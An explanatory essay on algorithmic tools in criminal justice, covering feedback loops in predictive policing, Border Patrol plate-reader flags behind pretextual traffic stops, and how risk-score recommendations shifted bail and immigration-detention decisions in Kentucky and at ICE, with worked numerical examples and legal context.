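estimated rate in an area = background rate + a boost for each past incident there, which fades with time

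A burglary today therefore raises tomorrow's estimate a lot and next month's only a little. The formula uses no information about residents' race or income. But its estimates come from police records, so it forecasts where police will record crimes, which may not be where crimes happen.

Ensign and colleagues divide those records into reported and discovered incidents. A resident who comes home to a broken window can call the police no matter where officers are patrolling. A drug sale on a street corner will probably enter the records only if an officer sees it. Discovered incidents can create a feedback loop, because the forecast determines where officers look.

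### Two neighbourhoods and one officer

Ensign and colleagues model the loop with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour as the one drawn. The share of red balls is therefore both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the patrol.

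The model's assumptions favour the police, since the officer discovers crime at its true rate in both places and has no prejudice about either.

Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on any visit to either neighbourhood, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first discovery is in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so A gets two thirds of the patrols and the next discovery has a two-thirds chance of being there too. The process has no tendency to return A's share of patrols to half. The share eventually settles at a random value, and with this starting point every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

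A longer initial record makes the result less random but no more accurate. The long-run share of red balls follows a beta distribution whose average is the urn's starting share. With 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the starting share is 62%, and the long-run share would almost certainly be between 57% and 66%, even though the neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime. The crime rate affects only how fast the balls accumulate. If the department instead tossed a coin to decide where to send the officer, its new records would soon show similar amounts of crime in both neighbourhoods.

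If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the correct share of patrols for A is 10/21, or 47.6%. If patrols follow that split for 1,000 days, the officer makes about 48 discoveries in A and 58 in B, so only 45% of the new records come from A. The difference in crime is counted twice, because B gets more visits and each visit there yields more discoveries on average. The new records lower A's share of patrols, which lowers its share of the next records, and so on. Ensign and colleagues prove that all the patrols end up in B.

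The proof is about the long run, and the drift can be very slow. In this version of the urn, A's records grow roughly as B's records to the power 10/11. If both neighbourhoods start with 100 records, B would need about 205,000 before it had twice as many as A. The drift is faster when the rates are further apart or when the system discards old data. Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's limited memory by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day.

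A commander who only wanted to discover as much crime as possible might be happy to send every patrol to B. Ensign and colleagues instead assume the goal is to give each neighbourhood the same share of patrols as it has of crime. Whichever goal is right, the records would eventually show almost no crime in A, even though it has nearly as much as B.

### Adding residents' reports

Reports reach the police from both neighbourhoods every day, so they should correct the estimate. They do, but only partly.

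Suppose the true rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, residents report crimes at those rates, and the system gives equal weight to reports and discoveries. A has one third of the crime, so it should get 33.3% of the patrols. Let x be the share it gets. On an average day, the weighted new records are

from A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10x = 0.05 + 0.05x

from B: 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20(1 − x) = 0.20 − 0.10x

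With x at the correct 33.3%, A supplies only 28.6% of the new records, so its share of patrols falls. It stops falling when A's share of new records equals its share of patrols:

x = (0.05 + 0.05x) / (0.25 − 0.05x)

This simplifies to x² − 4x + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √3, or 26.8%. This point is stable, so more data from the same arrangement will not change it. Repeating the calculation with other weights shows how much the result depends on them.

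| Weight on residents' reports | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 8.9% |
| 25% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 26.8% |
| 90% | 32.5% |
| 100% | 33.3% |

With equal weights, A loses about a fifth of the patrols it should have, which is far from a runaway loop. But a department that records mostly what its own officers find would be near the top of the table.

### Discounting discoveries

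Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that changes only the forecasting software's input. The more likely the patrol was to visit a neighbourhood, the less its discoveries there should count. With two neighbourhoods, the department keeps each discovery in the data with a probability equal to the chance that the patrol would have gone to the other neighbourhood.

Suppose A gets 90% of the patrols and both neighbourhoods have a 10% crime rate. In 1,000 days the officer makes 90 discoveries in A and 10 in B. The department keeps a tenth of the discoveries from A and nine tenths of those from B, which leaves nine from each. If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, the retained discoveries are in the ratio 10 to 11 however the patrols are divided, so A's share of patrols settles at the correct 47.6%. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people who were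 more likely to be in the sample. Residents' reports don't need to be discounted this way, because they don't depend on where the officer patrols.

Discounting the crimes that patrols discover corrects the forecasts only if every neighbourhood has some chance of a visit. Departments using PredPol usually sent officers to the areas with the highest forecasts, and discounting cannot replace the missing data from areas that officers never visited. A department would have to send some patrols at random and explain to residents why it was sending officers where it expected less crime.

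The discount corrects for where officers went, but not for what they did there. It does not remove the error that arises when officers search more people in one neighbourhood than in another, or ignore in one place what they would record elsewhere. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if discovered and reported crimes do not follow the true crime rate.

### Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

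The urn model builds on a simulation that Kristian Lum and William Isaac published in 2016. They ran PredPol's algorithm on Oakland's police drug-crime records and compared its forecasts with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health data. When they added the crimes that extra patrols would discover, the algorithm kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods, and its forecasts moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

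The Oakland data that Ensign and colleagues reused show how misleading such records can be. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7. Estimated drug use was 3.69 incidents a day in the first and 2.36 in the second, so the first had 87 times as many records but only about 1.6 times as much drug use. On those estimates, it should have received 61% of the patrols shared between the two, but in the urn model it received all of them. PredPol's algorithm gave very different results from one simulated year to the next, and with the correction its results fluctuated around the right share.

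Lum and Isaac's Oakland study was an important warning, but it looked at a crime that police mostly discover themselves, and Oakland's police were not using the forecasts. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

A randomized trial in Los Angeles tested the system on actual patrols. The algorithm chose 20 hotspots on some days, and human analysts chose 20 on others. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial's researchers found no significant racial differences in arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. Two of those researchers, Jeffrey Brantingham and George Mohler, had helped found PredPol, though random assignment makes it harder for a founder's hopes to affect the result.

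This is good evidence that replacing the analysts with the algorithm did not immediately change the racial pattern of arrests, but it is poor evidence about feedback. The analysts worked from the same department's records, so both methods could have had the same bias. Arrests made on the algorithm's days also went into the records that the analysts used later, which would have hidden any difference between the two methods. The trial covered forecasts of burglary and vehicle crime, which victims usually report, so any feedback loop should have been weak.

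Semsar and colleagues simulated a longer period using Baltimore's crime records. They compared PredPol with hot spots policing, an older method that maps where past crimes cluster and sends officers there. One version of the hotspot map used a month of records and another used a year or more. Each simulation ran for 300 days. The eight settings combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and the presence or absence of reports from residents. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime, two had a 75% chance, and so on. Detected and reported crimes then determined the next day's patrols.

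PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, on average over the 300 days. In five settings, it also had the smallest gap in average police share between Black and White neighbourhoods. But patrols became more uneven across neighbourhoods in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with the one-month hotspot map and in three with the longer map. By the last day, the longer map was detecting the most crime in six settings. A city that tried PredPol for a few weeks might therefore have good reasons to choose it but later regret the decision.

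Contrary to what the Oakland work would suggest, the direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the researchers put into PredPol. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, and in most settings towards White neighbourhoods when it used all crimes. In some settings the racial gap narrowed for a while, because patrols were at first concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods and were moving towards the other's.

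These results come from a computer model that treated recorded crime as all crime, gave every neighbourhood the same 40% reporting rate, and assumed that patrols deter no one. It can compare how the methods behave, but it cannot measure how unfair any of them would be to Baltimore's residents. Its most useful result is that the older method had feedback problems too. Feedback is therefore an objection to patrolling by past records, whether police use software or a map with pins in it, and getting rid of the software would not answer it.

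### Systems that use only reported crime

PredPol's makers answered the feedback objection by saying that their system relied on victims' reports and did not forecast drug crime. Ensign and colleagues describe the model as using both reported incidents and those police discovered themselves. The formula treats all incidents alike, so whether it used discovered incidents in a given city depends on which records the police department supplied. The Los Angeles trial used almost only reported incidents because of the crimes it covered.

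Using only reports stops the runaway process, as the last row of the table shows, but it leaves another bias in place because people in some areas report less crime. In a simulation of Bogotá described by Semsar and colleagues, Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues used the city's actual differences in reporting. The models predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of the true level of crime. If two districts each have 100 crimes, and residents report 60 in one and 30 in the other, the first will get two thirds of the patrols. This error does not grow by itself, but more data will not remove it.

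It would also send too few patrols to districts whose residents distrust the police too much to call them, which is the reverse of the usual complaint. And reports may not be wholly independent of patrols. People may find it easier to report a crime to an officer already on their street, or may stop calling after a bad experience with one. Either would restore the feedback loop between patrols and the data used to direct them.

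Police can identify lasting hotspots of violence by combining their own data with hospital and ambulance records, as *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) points out. A stabbing victim will usually need a hospital whether or not a patrol was nearby, but this approach would not work for burglary.

### Drivers with unusual routes

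Officers sent to a street by a place-based forecast still have to find a reason to suspect somebody there, whereas the US Border Patrol uses prediction to select the person. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation based partly on interviews with eight former officials, revealed how the programme works.

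Roadside cameras, some hidden in traffic barrels, photograph number plates. Software uses the photographs to record where each vehicle has been, and an algorithm flags unusual routes for a person to inspect. Drivers have come under suspicion for making a short trip to the border region, using a rental car or taking back roads. Agents may then ask local police to stop the car. The officer looks for a traffic violation and does not mention the tip. Police call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops.

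In February 2025, an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. The Border Patrol had requested the stop. A search found no contraband, but the officer arrested Gutierrez Lugo on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers of his delivery business. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to keep the cash and the truck. The employer estimates that clearing the driver's name and recovering the trailer cost $20,000 in legal fees.

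Even a gap in the camera data can count against a driver. In *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) describes how an officer stopped Grace Knowles during a road trip in 2025. Knowles says he told her that her travel patterns were suspicious, and that he had thought she was lying about visiting New Orleans because the system had no sightings of her car there. By her account, a brochure from a whiskey museum persuaded him that she was telling the truth. She remembers the officer saying he was with the FBI, though Stanley thinks it possible that the Border Patrol's programme was behind the stop. Her account illustrates an error also seen in Oakland, that of treating the places where police have collected data as the places where things happened.

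### Who formed the suspicion

When an algorithm flags a car for taking an odd route, the officer who stops it has the legal authority to do so but may know only that someone wants the car searched. The agent who sent the tip may know little more than that the algorithm flagged the car. The algorithm's designers decided what counts as an odd route but never considered this driver. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, argues that software is coming to replace the evidence on which police are supposed to act. In his clearest example, from immigration enforcement, an officer testified that a raid under court review was based on a lead from ELITE, a Palantir targeting tool, and that he did not know what data had produced the tool's recommendations.

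American courts mostly avoid asking where the suspicion came from. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a traffic stop is lawful under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, if the officer has probable cause to believe the driver broke a traffic law. The officer's real motive does not matter. If Gutierrez Lugo was speeding, the officer could stop him regardless of how the Border Patrol's algorithm had assessed his route.

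Under *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), police may not prolong a traffic stop beyond the time needed to handle the traffic violation unless they have reasonable suspicion of another crime, based on specific facts they can state. They may rely on a request from another agency, but under *United States v. Hensley* (1985) that agency must itself have had reasonable suspicion. Officers may also combine facts that would seem innocent separately, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), a Border Patrol case. A driver's route might therefore contribute to reasonable suspicion, but someone must be able to tell a court what was suspicious about it beyond the fact that a system flagged it.

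In practice, a driver can't challenge the stop without knowing about the tip. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol tried to keep the programme out of police reports and court documents, and even proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details. By contrast, a defendant whose judge receives a risk score may at least have a lawyer who can ask about it.

Sheriff's deputies in Bexar County, Texas, stopped Alek Schott in March 2022 after he had made an overnight business trip towards the border. They held him for more than an hour and searched his truck. Schott sued, and through the lawsuit he learned that a deputy, Joel Babb, had received a tip about him. WCBM's *Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff’s Illegal AI Spying Scheme* (2026), a repost from a conservative news site, reports that the tip came through a WhatsApp group from a man Babb knew only as "Kiki". Babb testified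 that federal agents used plate scans to watch travel patterns, but the published accounts do not establish that an algorithm, rather than a person looking at the data, first picked out Schott's truck.

The deputies said Schott had drifted out of his lane, but his dashboard camera showed that he had not. In September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable and awarded him $76. *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) reports that the verdict centred on evidence that the stated violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The verdict made the county answer for the invented traffic offence, but no one had to answer for the judgement that an overnight trip was suspicious. If Schott had really crossed the line, his case against the stop itself would have been much weaker.

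Judges may yet restrict the searches behind such tips. Courts have generally allowed police to photograph plates on public roads, but a large network of cameras can reconstruct months of someone's movements. Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that a deputy started following a rental car only because it had California plates, then searched plate-reader records without a warrant, and that a judge suppressed evidence in the case. The ruling concerns a search by a deputy, whereas an algorithm that examines every driver's route searches everyone's records before police have a suspect.

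### What police say in defence

Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, told Tau and Burke that plate readers help it identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that strict policies, federal law and the Constitution govern their use. It declined to discuss specific operations, citing national security. One former official said agents had always developed hunches about smugglers' routes and then found a legal basis for a stop, and described the software as a more sophisticated version of this. That is a fair point about the agents' methods, but the programme monitors millions of drivers, far more than an agent could by watching one road on a hunch.

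Plate readers also have uses that involve no prediction. Greenwood (2026), in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, mentions finding stolen vehicles and developing leads in investigations. In those cases police are looking for a car connected to a crime they already know about.

The defence of place-based systems is stronger. R Street Institute argues that crime is concentrated in a small number of places, that hot spots policing has some of the best evidence in criminology, and that forecasting extends it. Mohler and colleagues reported in 2015 that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime in Los Angeles by 7.4%. Jorgensen and colleagues state that evaluations of such tools have not shown that they prevent crime. However, the two evaluations they cite covered other systems, in Shreveport and Chicago, and the Chicago system scored people rather than places.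 The evidence on whether forecasts improve on ordinary hotspot maps is limited and mixed.

Jorgensen and colleagues also asked 30 people in Britain, working in small groups, to assess uses of AI. Half were police officers and the rest were community representatives and academics, so the participants were not only the tools' usual critics. All three groups that rated hotspot prediction called it a medium risk, acceptable in specific contexts with rigorous checks, while all four that rated predictive profiling of individuals called it unacceptable.

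The Border Patrol's case depends on how often its flags are right, and the only available figures conflict. One former agent said the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he learned which patterns to look for. An official from another sector knew of no successful seizures based on plate patterns alone. After finding nothing in Schott's truck, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

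An 85% hit rate looks unlikely for the algorithm alone. Suppose 100 of a million drivers are smugglers, and the algorithm flags 90 of them and one in a thousand of the other drivers. It will flag about 1,000 innocent drivers, and only 8% of the flagged cars will contain contraband. To reach 85%, it could flag no more than 16 innocent drivers. An agent who picked out the best leads could do much better than the algorithm, but then the 85% would measure the agent's judgement.

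The agency could settle the matter by counting every flagged car that police stopped, including those in which they found nothing. Whisper stops make that count harder, because police can record a fruitless one as a warning about a lane change, with no sign that the flag was wrong. The files may also contain false reports of success. In Schott's case, according to WCBM, deputies wrote that they had found traces of drugs, but their body cameras did not show any. Since the agency does not explain how its system learns, outsiders cannot tell whether such reports go back into the algorithm as confirmation.

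## Bail recommendations and the judge's risk of blame

Bail judges in Kentucky decide whether a defendant must put up money to leave jail before trial. They could already use risk scores when a new state law in June 2011 gave them a recommendation based on those scores. A bail judge is publicly responsible for the decision, unlike a Border Patrol agent who arranges a whisper stop and can stay out of the record.

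McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Someone can lose a job after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

### Adding advice to an existing score

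In Kentucky in 2011, a court officer interviewed each defendant and worked through a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. Being charged while another case was pending added 7 points, for example, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then phoned a judge to describe the case, and could mention the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes.

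After House Bill 463, officers had to report the risk level in these calls, and the law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". The checklist and the scoring stayed the same.

Courts usually introduce a score and a recommendation together. If judges then change their decisions, nobody can tell whether they are responding to new information about the defendants or to the recommendation. In Kentucky, however, a law introduced only the recommendation, and a defendant with 10 points was rated moderate risk both before and after it.

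*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to test two theories. If a recommendation matters only because it informs judges about risk, it should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk level. If it also protects judges from blame, they should have become more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants, but not towards high-risk ones.

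If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, anyone can see that the decision turned out badly, but if a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble and come to court, nobody will know. A judge who cares about reputation will therefore lean towards money bail. But if the legislature has recommended release, it takes some of the blame when the defendant commits a crime.

### How much judges changed

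Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Under the same law, police had to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences to keep the mix of cases comparable.

Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After it, that share rose by 15 percentage points, or about 50%, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants.

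Albright also compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. After the law, those who scored 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those who scored 14. Besides the recommendation, judges heard "moderate" for those who scored 13 and "high" for those who scored 14, and more of the higher-scoring group had a previous felony conviction. But these other differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation. Since 16% of defendants who scored 14 got lenient bail, this is an increase of about 40%.

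Even that figure may be too high, because some judges may not have heard the risk levels until the law required officers to report them. To estimate how often judges had already been using the levels, Albright looked at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. The label made a difference of 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases.

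In the other 20% of cases, the law introduced the label and the recommendation together. If the label explained the whole 6.5-point gap before the law, even though judges saw it in only 80% of cases, its full effect would be 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points. Subtracting a fifth of that, 1.6 points, from the 6.2 points leaves 4.6. The recommendation alone therefore raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%, for defendants near the cut-off.

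A simpler check supports this result. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and scored zero, so judges hardly needed a label to recognise them as low-risk. The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The main weakness is that the data from before the law cover less than three months, because Kentucky had changed its scoring method that March. The gap at the cut-off is therefore much less certain before the law than after it.

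### Evidence about blame

Albright's results show that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk. But Albright only inferred from the pattern of decisions that lower liability was the reason. The court records do not show what judges and officers discussed or what judges feared. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's authority, or because following it saved them from having to give a reason. The paper's current abstract refers more broadly to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which could cover these explanations too.

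The evidence on blame is mostly anecdotal. Judges in New York City told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. The district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a defendant who later committed a lethal crime. Critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the defendant's risk assessment.

Elections provide a better test, because they change the risk of public criticism without changing the information a score gives about a defendant. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. This is good evidence that public scrutiny affects bail decisions,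 but weaker evidence about the role of recommendations, since judges might become harsher towards high-risk defendants before an election even without software advising it.

### When advice raises the cost of a mistake

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) modelled a judge who expects to suffer more for a mistake that goes against a recommendation. As an invented example, suppose that jailing someone needlessly is a loss of 1, and releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court is a loss of 3. If the judge puts the risk of misconduct at p, the expected loss is 3p for release and 1 − p for jail. These are equal when p is 25%, so the judge should release anyone whose risk is below that.

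Suppose the software recommends jail, and the judge expects an extra penalty of 6, perhaps from an audit or hostile publicity, if a release against this advice goes wrong. The expected cost of release becomes 9p, and the judge releases only people whose risk is at most 10%. If the software instead recommends release, and the judge expects an extra penalty of 2 for needlessly jailing someone, the expected cost of jail becomes 3(1 − p) and the threshold rises to 50%.

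| Recommendation | Cost to the judge of needless jailing | Cost to the judge of a bad release | Highest risk at which the judge releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Jail | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Release | 3 | 3 | 50% |

The penalties fall on the judge and do not change the harm to anyone else. After a "jail" recommendation, the judge will jail a defendant with a 20% risk, which causes an expected harm to society of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for release. After a "release" recommendation, the judge will release a defendant with a 40% risk, which causes an expected harm of 1.2, compared with 0.6 for jail. McLaughlin and Spiess expect the penalty for a bad release to be larger in practice, because needless jailing is rarely discovered.

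These risks are the judge's own estimates after taking the recommendation into account, so they include anything the judge learned from it. A recommendation that the judge interprets correctly can't make decisions worse on average if there are no penalties, but penalties can make it worse than no recommendation, especially if the software has little information that the judge lacks. The judge may have noticed something in court that the software could not take into account, but be afraid to act on it.

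McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest designing the software to recommend jail less often than it would if the judge cared only about the harm. They also suggest that the software sometimes give no recommendation, or withhold the score, when its prediction is uncertain. The judge then has no advice to defy and can go back to the 25% threshold. Withholding a score loses some information, but a borderline score is little help in choosing between jail and release. They prove that, with this neutral option, there is always some design that does at least as well as the judge alone or the software alone.

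That proof assumes that judges face no extra penalty when the software makes no recommendation, which depends on how people interpret the lack of one. In Kentucky, it meant that the defendant was high-risk, so a critic could have treated it as a warning. Judges do not seem to have taken it that way, since the rate of lenient bail for high-risk defendants hardly changed.

The model also assumes that the judge weighs the two mistakes correctly. A judge who fears headlines may give a bad release a weight of 9 even without any recommendation, and so release people only up to a risk of 10%. If a "release" recommendation removes the extra 6 by shifting blame to the legislature, the threshold returns to 25%. Protection from blame then improves the decision, and Albright suggests that recommendations can be useful in this way when officials and policymakers disagree about how serious the mistakes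 are.

### The power to set the cut-off

A risk score can't determine the right balance, so someone still has to choose it. In Kentucky, 90% of defendants scored below the cut-off of 14 and so qualified for the lenient recommendation, but judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32% of cases. A cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, and a cut-off of 2 would have pushed them to be harsher. All three cut-offs use the same predictions, so the legislature chose a much more lenient policy when it set the cut-off at 14.

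US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used its risk assessment tool to push decisions the other way. Officers use the tool when deciding whether to detain immigrants or release them while their cases proceed. It could originally recommend detention, release, release on bond or referral to a supervisor. In a court filing, *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), the political scientist David Hausman says the tool lost the bond option in about February 2015. On 5 June 2017, ICE also removed the option to recommend release and cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

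*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after the change. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, although the tool was making many more of them. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice.

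ICE changed its flight-risk scores at the same time, so Hausman, unlike Albright in Kentucky, could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the missing recommendation. Unlike judges, who are independent, ICE officers also answer to supervisors. Before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's expectation that officials have more to fear from a bad release, but officers who preferred detention for other reasons would have behaved the same way.

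Officers' preferences may also have shaped the tool. *The Human Factor* (Koulish, 2019) examined 1.4 million detention cases and 19 versions of the tool from 2012 to 2016, and concluded that officers' preferences help explain how ICE revised it. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020) reports that officers began departing from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, and that the June revision then built their practice into the software. This is a feedback loop without automatic retraining, because the agency revised the tool to recommend what officers were already doing when they overrode it. Releases fell suddenly when the June revision took effect, so it did more than record existing practice.

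Whoever sets the cut-off can change thousands of decisions without hearing a case. Kentucky's legislature did this in a public law, which voters could read and lawmakers had to defend. ICE did it by changing its software, and Hausman argues that agencies should make such changes as openly as any other change of policy. Albright's findings weaken the defence a developer may offer, that its recommendation is only advice, because Kentucky's judges had plenty of other information and the recommendation still changed what they did. When researchers found racial bias in a healthcare algorithm in 2019, the company behind it made a similar defence, describing its recommendation as just one of many pieces of data that informed decisions about patients.

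Kentucky later took some decisions away from judges. In a separate paper on bail reform, Albright (2025) describes a programme that automatically released eligible groups of defendants from 2013 to 2017. Under such a rule, judges need no protection from blame, but they also don't consider individual cases before release.

### Judges who override or ignore the advice

Judges often reject recommendations, even in Kentucky. After the law, they granted release without money bail to about 46% of the people recommended for it, up from 31%, and still required money or ordered detention for the rest. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites research in which Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

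The effect on jails was also smaller than the effect on bail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. This need not contradict Albright. Some defendants can pay money bail, so releasing them without it does not reduce the number of people in jail. The effect may also have faded, since *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Megan Stevenson, who first studied the Kentucky law, found that judges adjusted to the recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

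Reviewing the field in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that risk assessments have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and find no sign that judges rely on them too much. Much of the evidence is weak. They cite a review of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in incarceration, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

The strongest evidence that judges may not respond to bail recommendations comes from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risks that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout with the scores and a recommendation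 only in even-numbered cases.

In the first year's data, when judges had the printout, they released 705 of 948 defendants (74.4%) on a signed promise to return, compared with 705 of 943 (74.8%) when they did not have it. There were hints that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, but it had little effect overall.

The software was often harsher than the judges. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that in about a fifth of cases decided without the printout, the judge required only a signature but the software would have recommended cash bail. If judges faced a large penalty for defying a harsh recommendation, those who saw the printout should have demanded cash more often, but overall they hardly did. Perhaps they did not expect anyone to blame them for going against the printout. Kentucky's recommendation,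 by contrast, was backed by law and gave judges a defence for the choice they would otherwise have found risky.

In Pennsylvania, judges have almost entirely ignored a sentencing tool. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and officials there and found that judges dismissed the tool as "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". After years of public objections, the state's sentencing commission had reduced what judges saw to the words "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk, as a prompt to consider ordering a background report. Pruss attributes the tool's failure to these changes, local habits about ordering reports and poor communication with judges. Judges also risk little blame by ignoring the prompt, because it does not recommend a particular sentence.

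### Judging overrides when outcomes are missing

A judge who overrides the software may be correcting it or making a mistake. To tell which, a researcher needs to know what defendants would have done if released, but courts can observe pretrial misconduct only among those who were released. Lenders similarly can't observe whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same score, and a judge jails 40 of them because of something worrying in the police report. Of the 60 released, 6 commit misconduct, a rate of 10%. If 16 of the jailed defendants would also have committed misconduct, the true rate for all 100 is 22%. A researcher who assumed that the jailed defendants were like the released ones would underestimate the risk and miss that the judge had jailed the riskier people. A model trained on the court's records would make the same error.

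Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated the missing outcomes. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city that assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges dealt with similar defendants. In an invented example, misconduct is 10% among people released by judges who release 70% of defendants, 12% for judges who release 80%, and 14% for those who release 90%. Extending that trend gives an estimate of 16% if judges released everyone. The method depends on the same trend holding for defendants whom almost every judge detains.

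The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. This separates a judge's skill at predicting misconduct from a preference for leniency, which the algorithm's predictions give no special reason to correct.

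By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen overrides at random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% beat the algorithm and, in doing so, generally narrowed the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the sample had only 62 judges, so this group is about six people.

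The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar defendants. They seem to have done better because they made good use of information the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges were also much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid but irrelevant event. Albright points out that it could also reflect fear of blame, since such a crime may draw public attention to lenient judges.

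These findings mean that the right to override is a weak safeguard when most judges in that city use it. Abolishing it, however, would lose what the best judges know. A court could instead try to identify the judges whose overrides improve decisions, but it would need good estimates of the missing outcomes. A newer trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Utah should help, because its data include all the information judges had when they decided. *Triage Score* (2026) uses these data to compare judges alone, judges with the software and the software alone.

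The missing outcomes can also create a feedback loop. Kentucky had used risk assessments since 1976 and built its 2011 checklist from its own court records, so earlier scores may have influenced who was released and therefore whose behaviour those records could include. Even for released defendants, rearrest records depend partly on where police patrol, so missed court dates are a more reliable measure.

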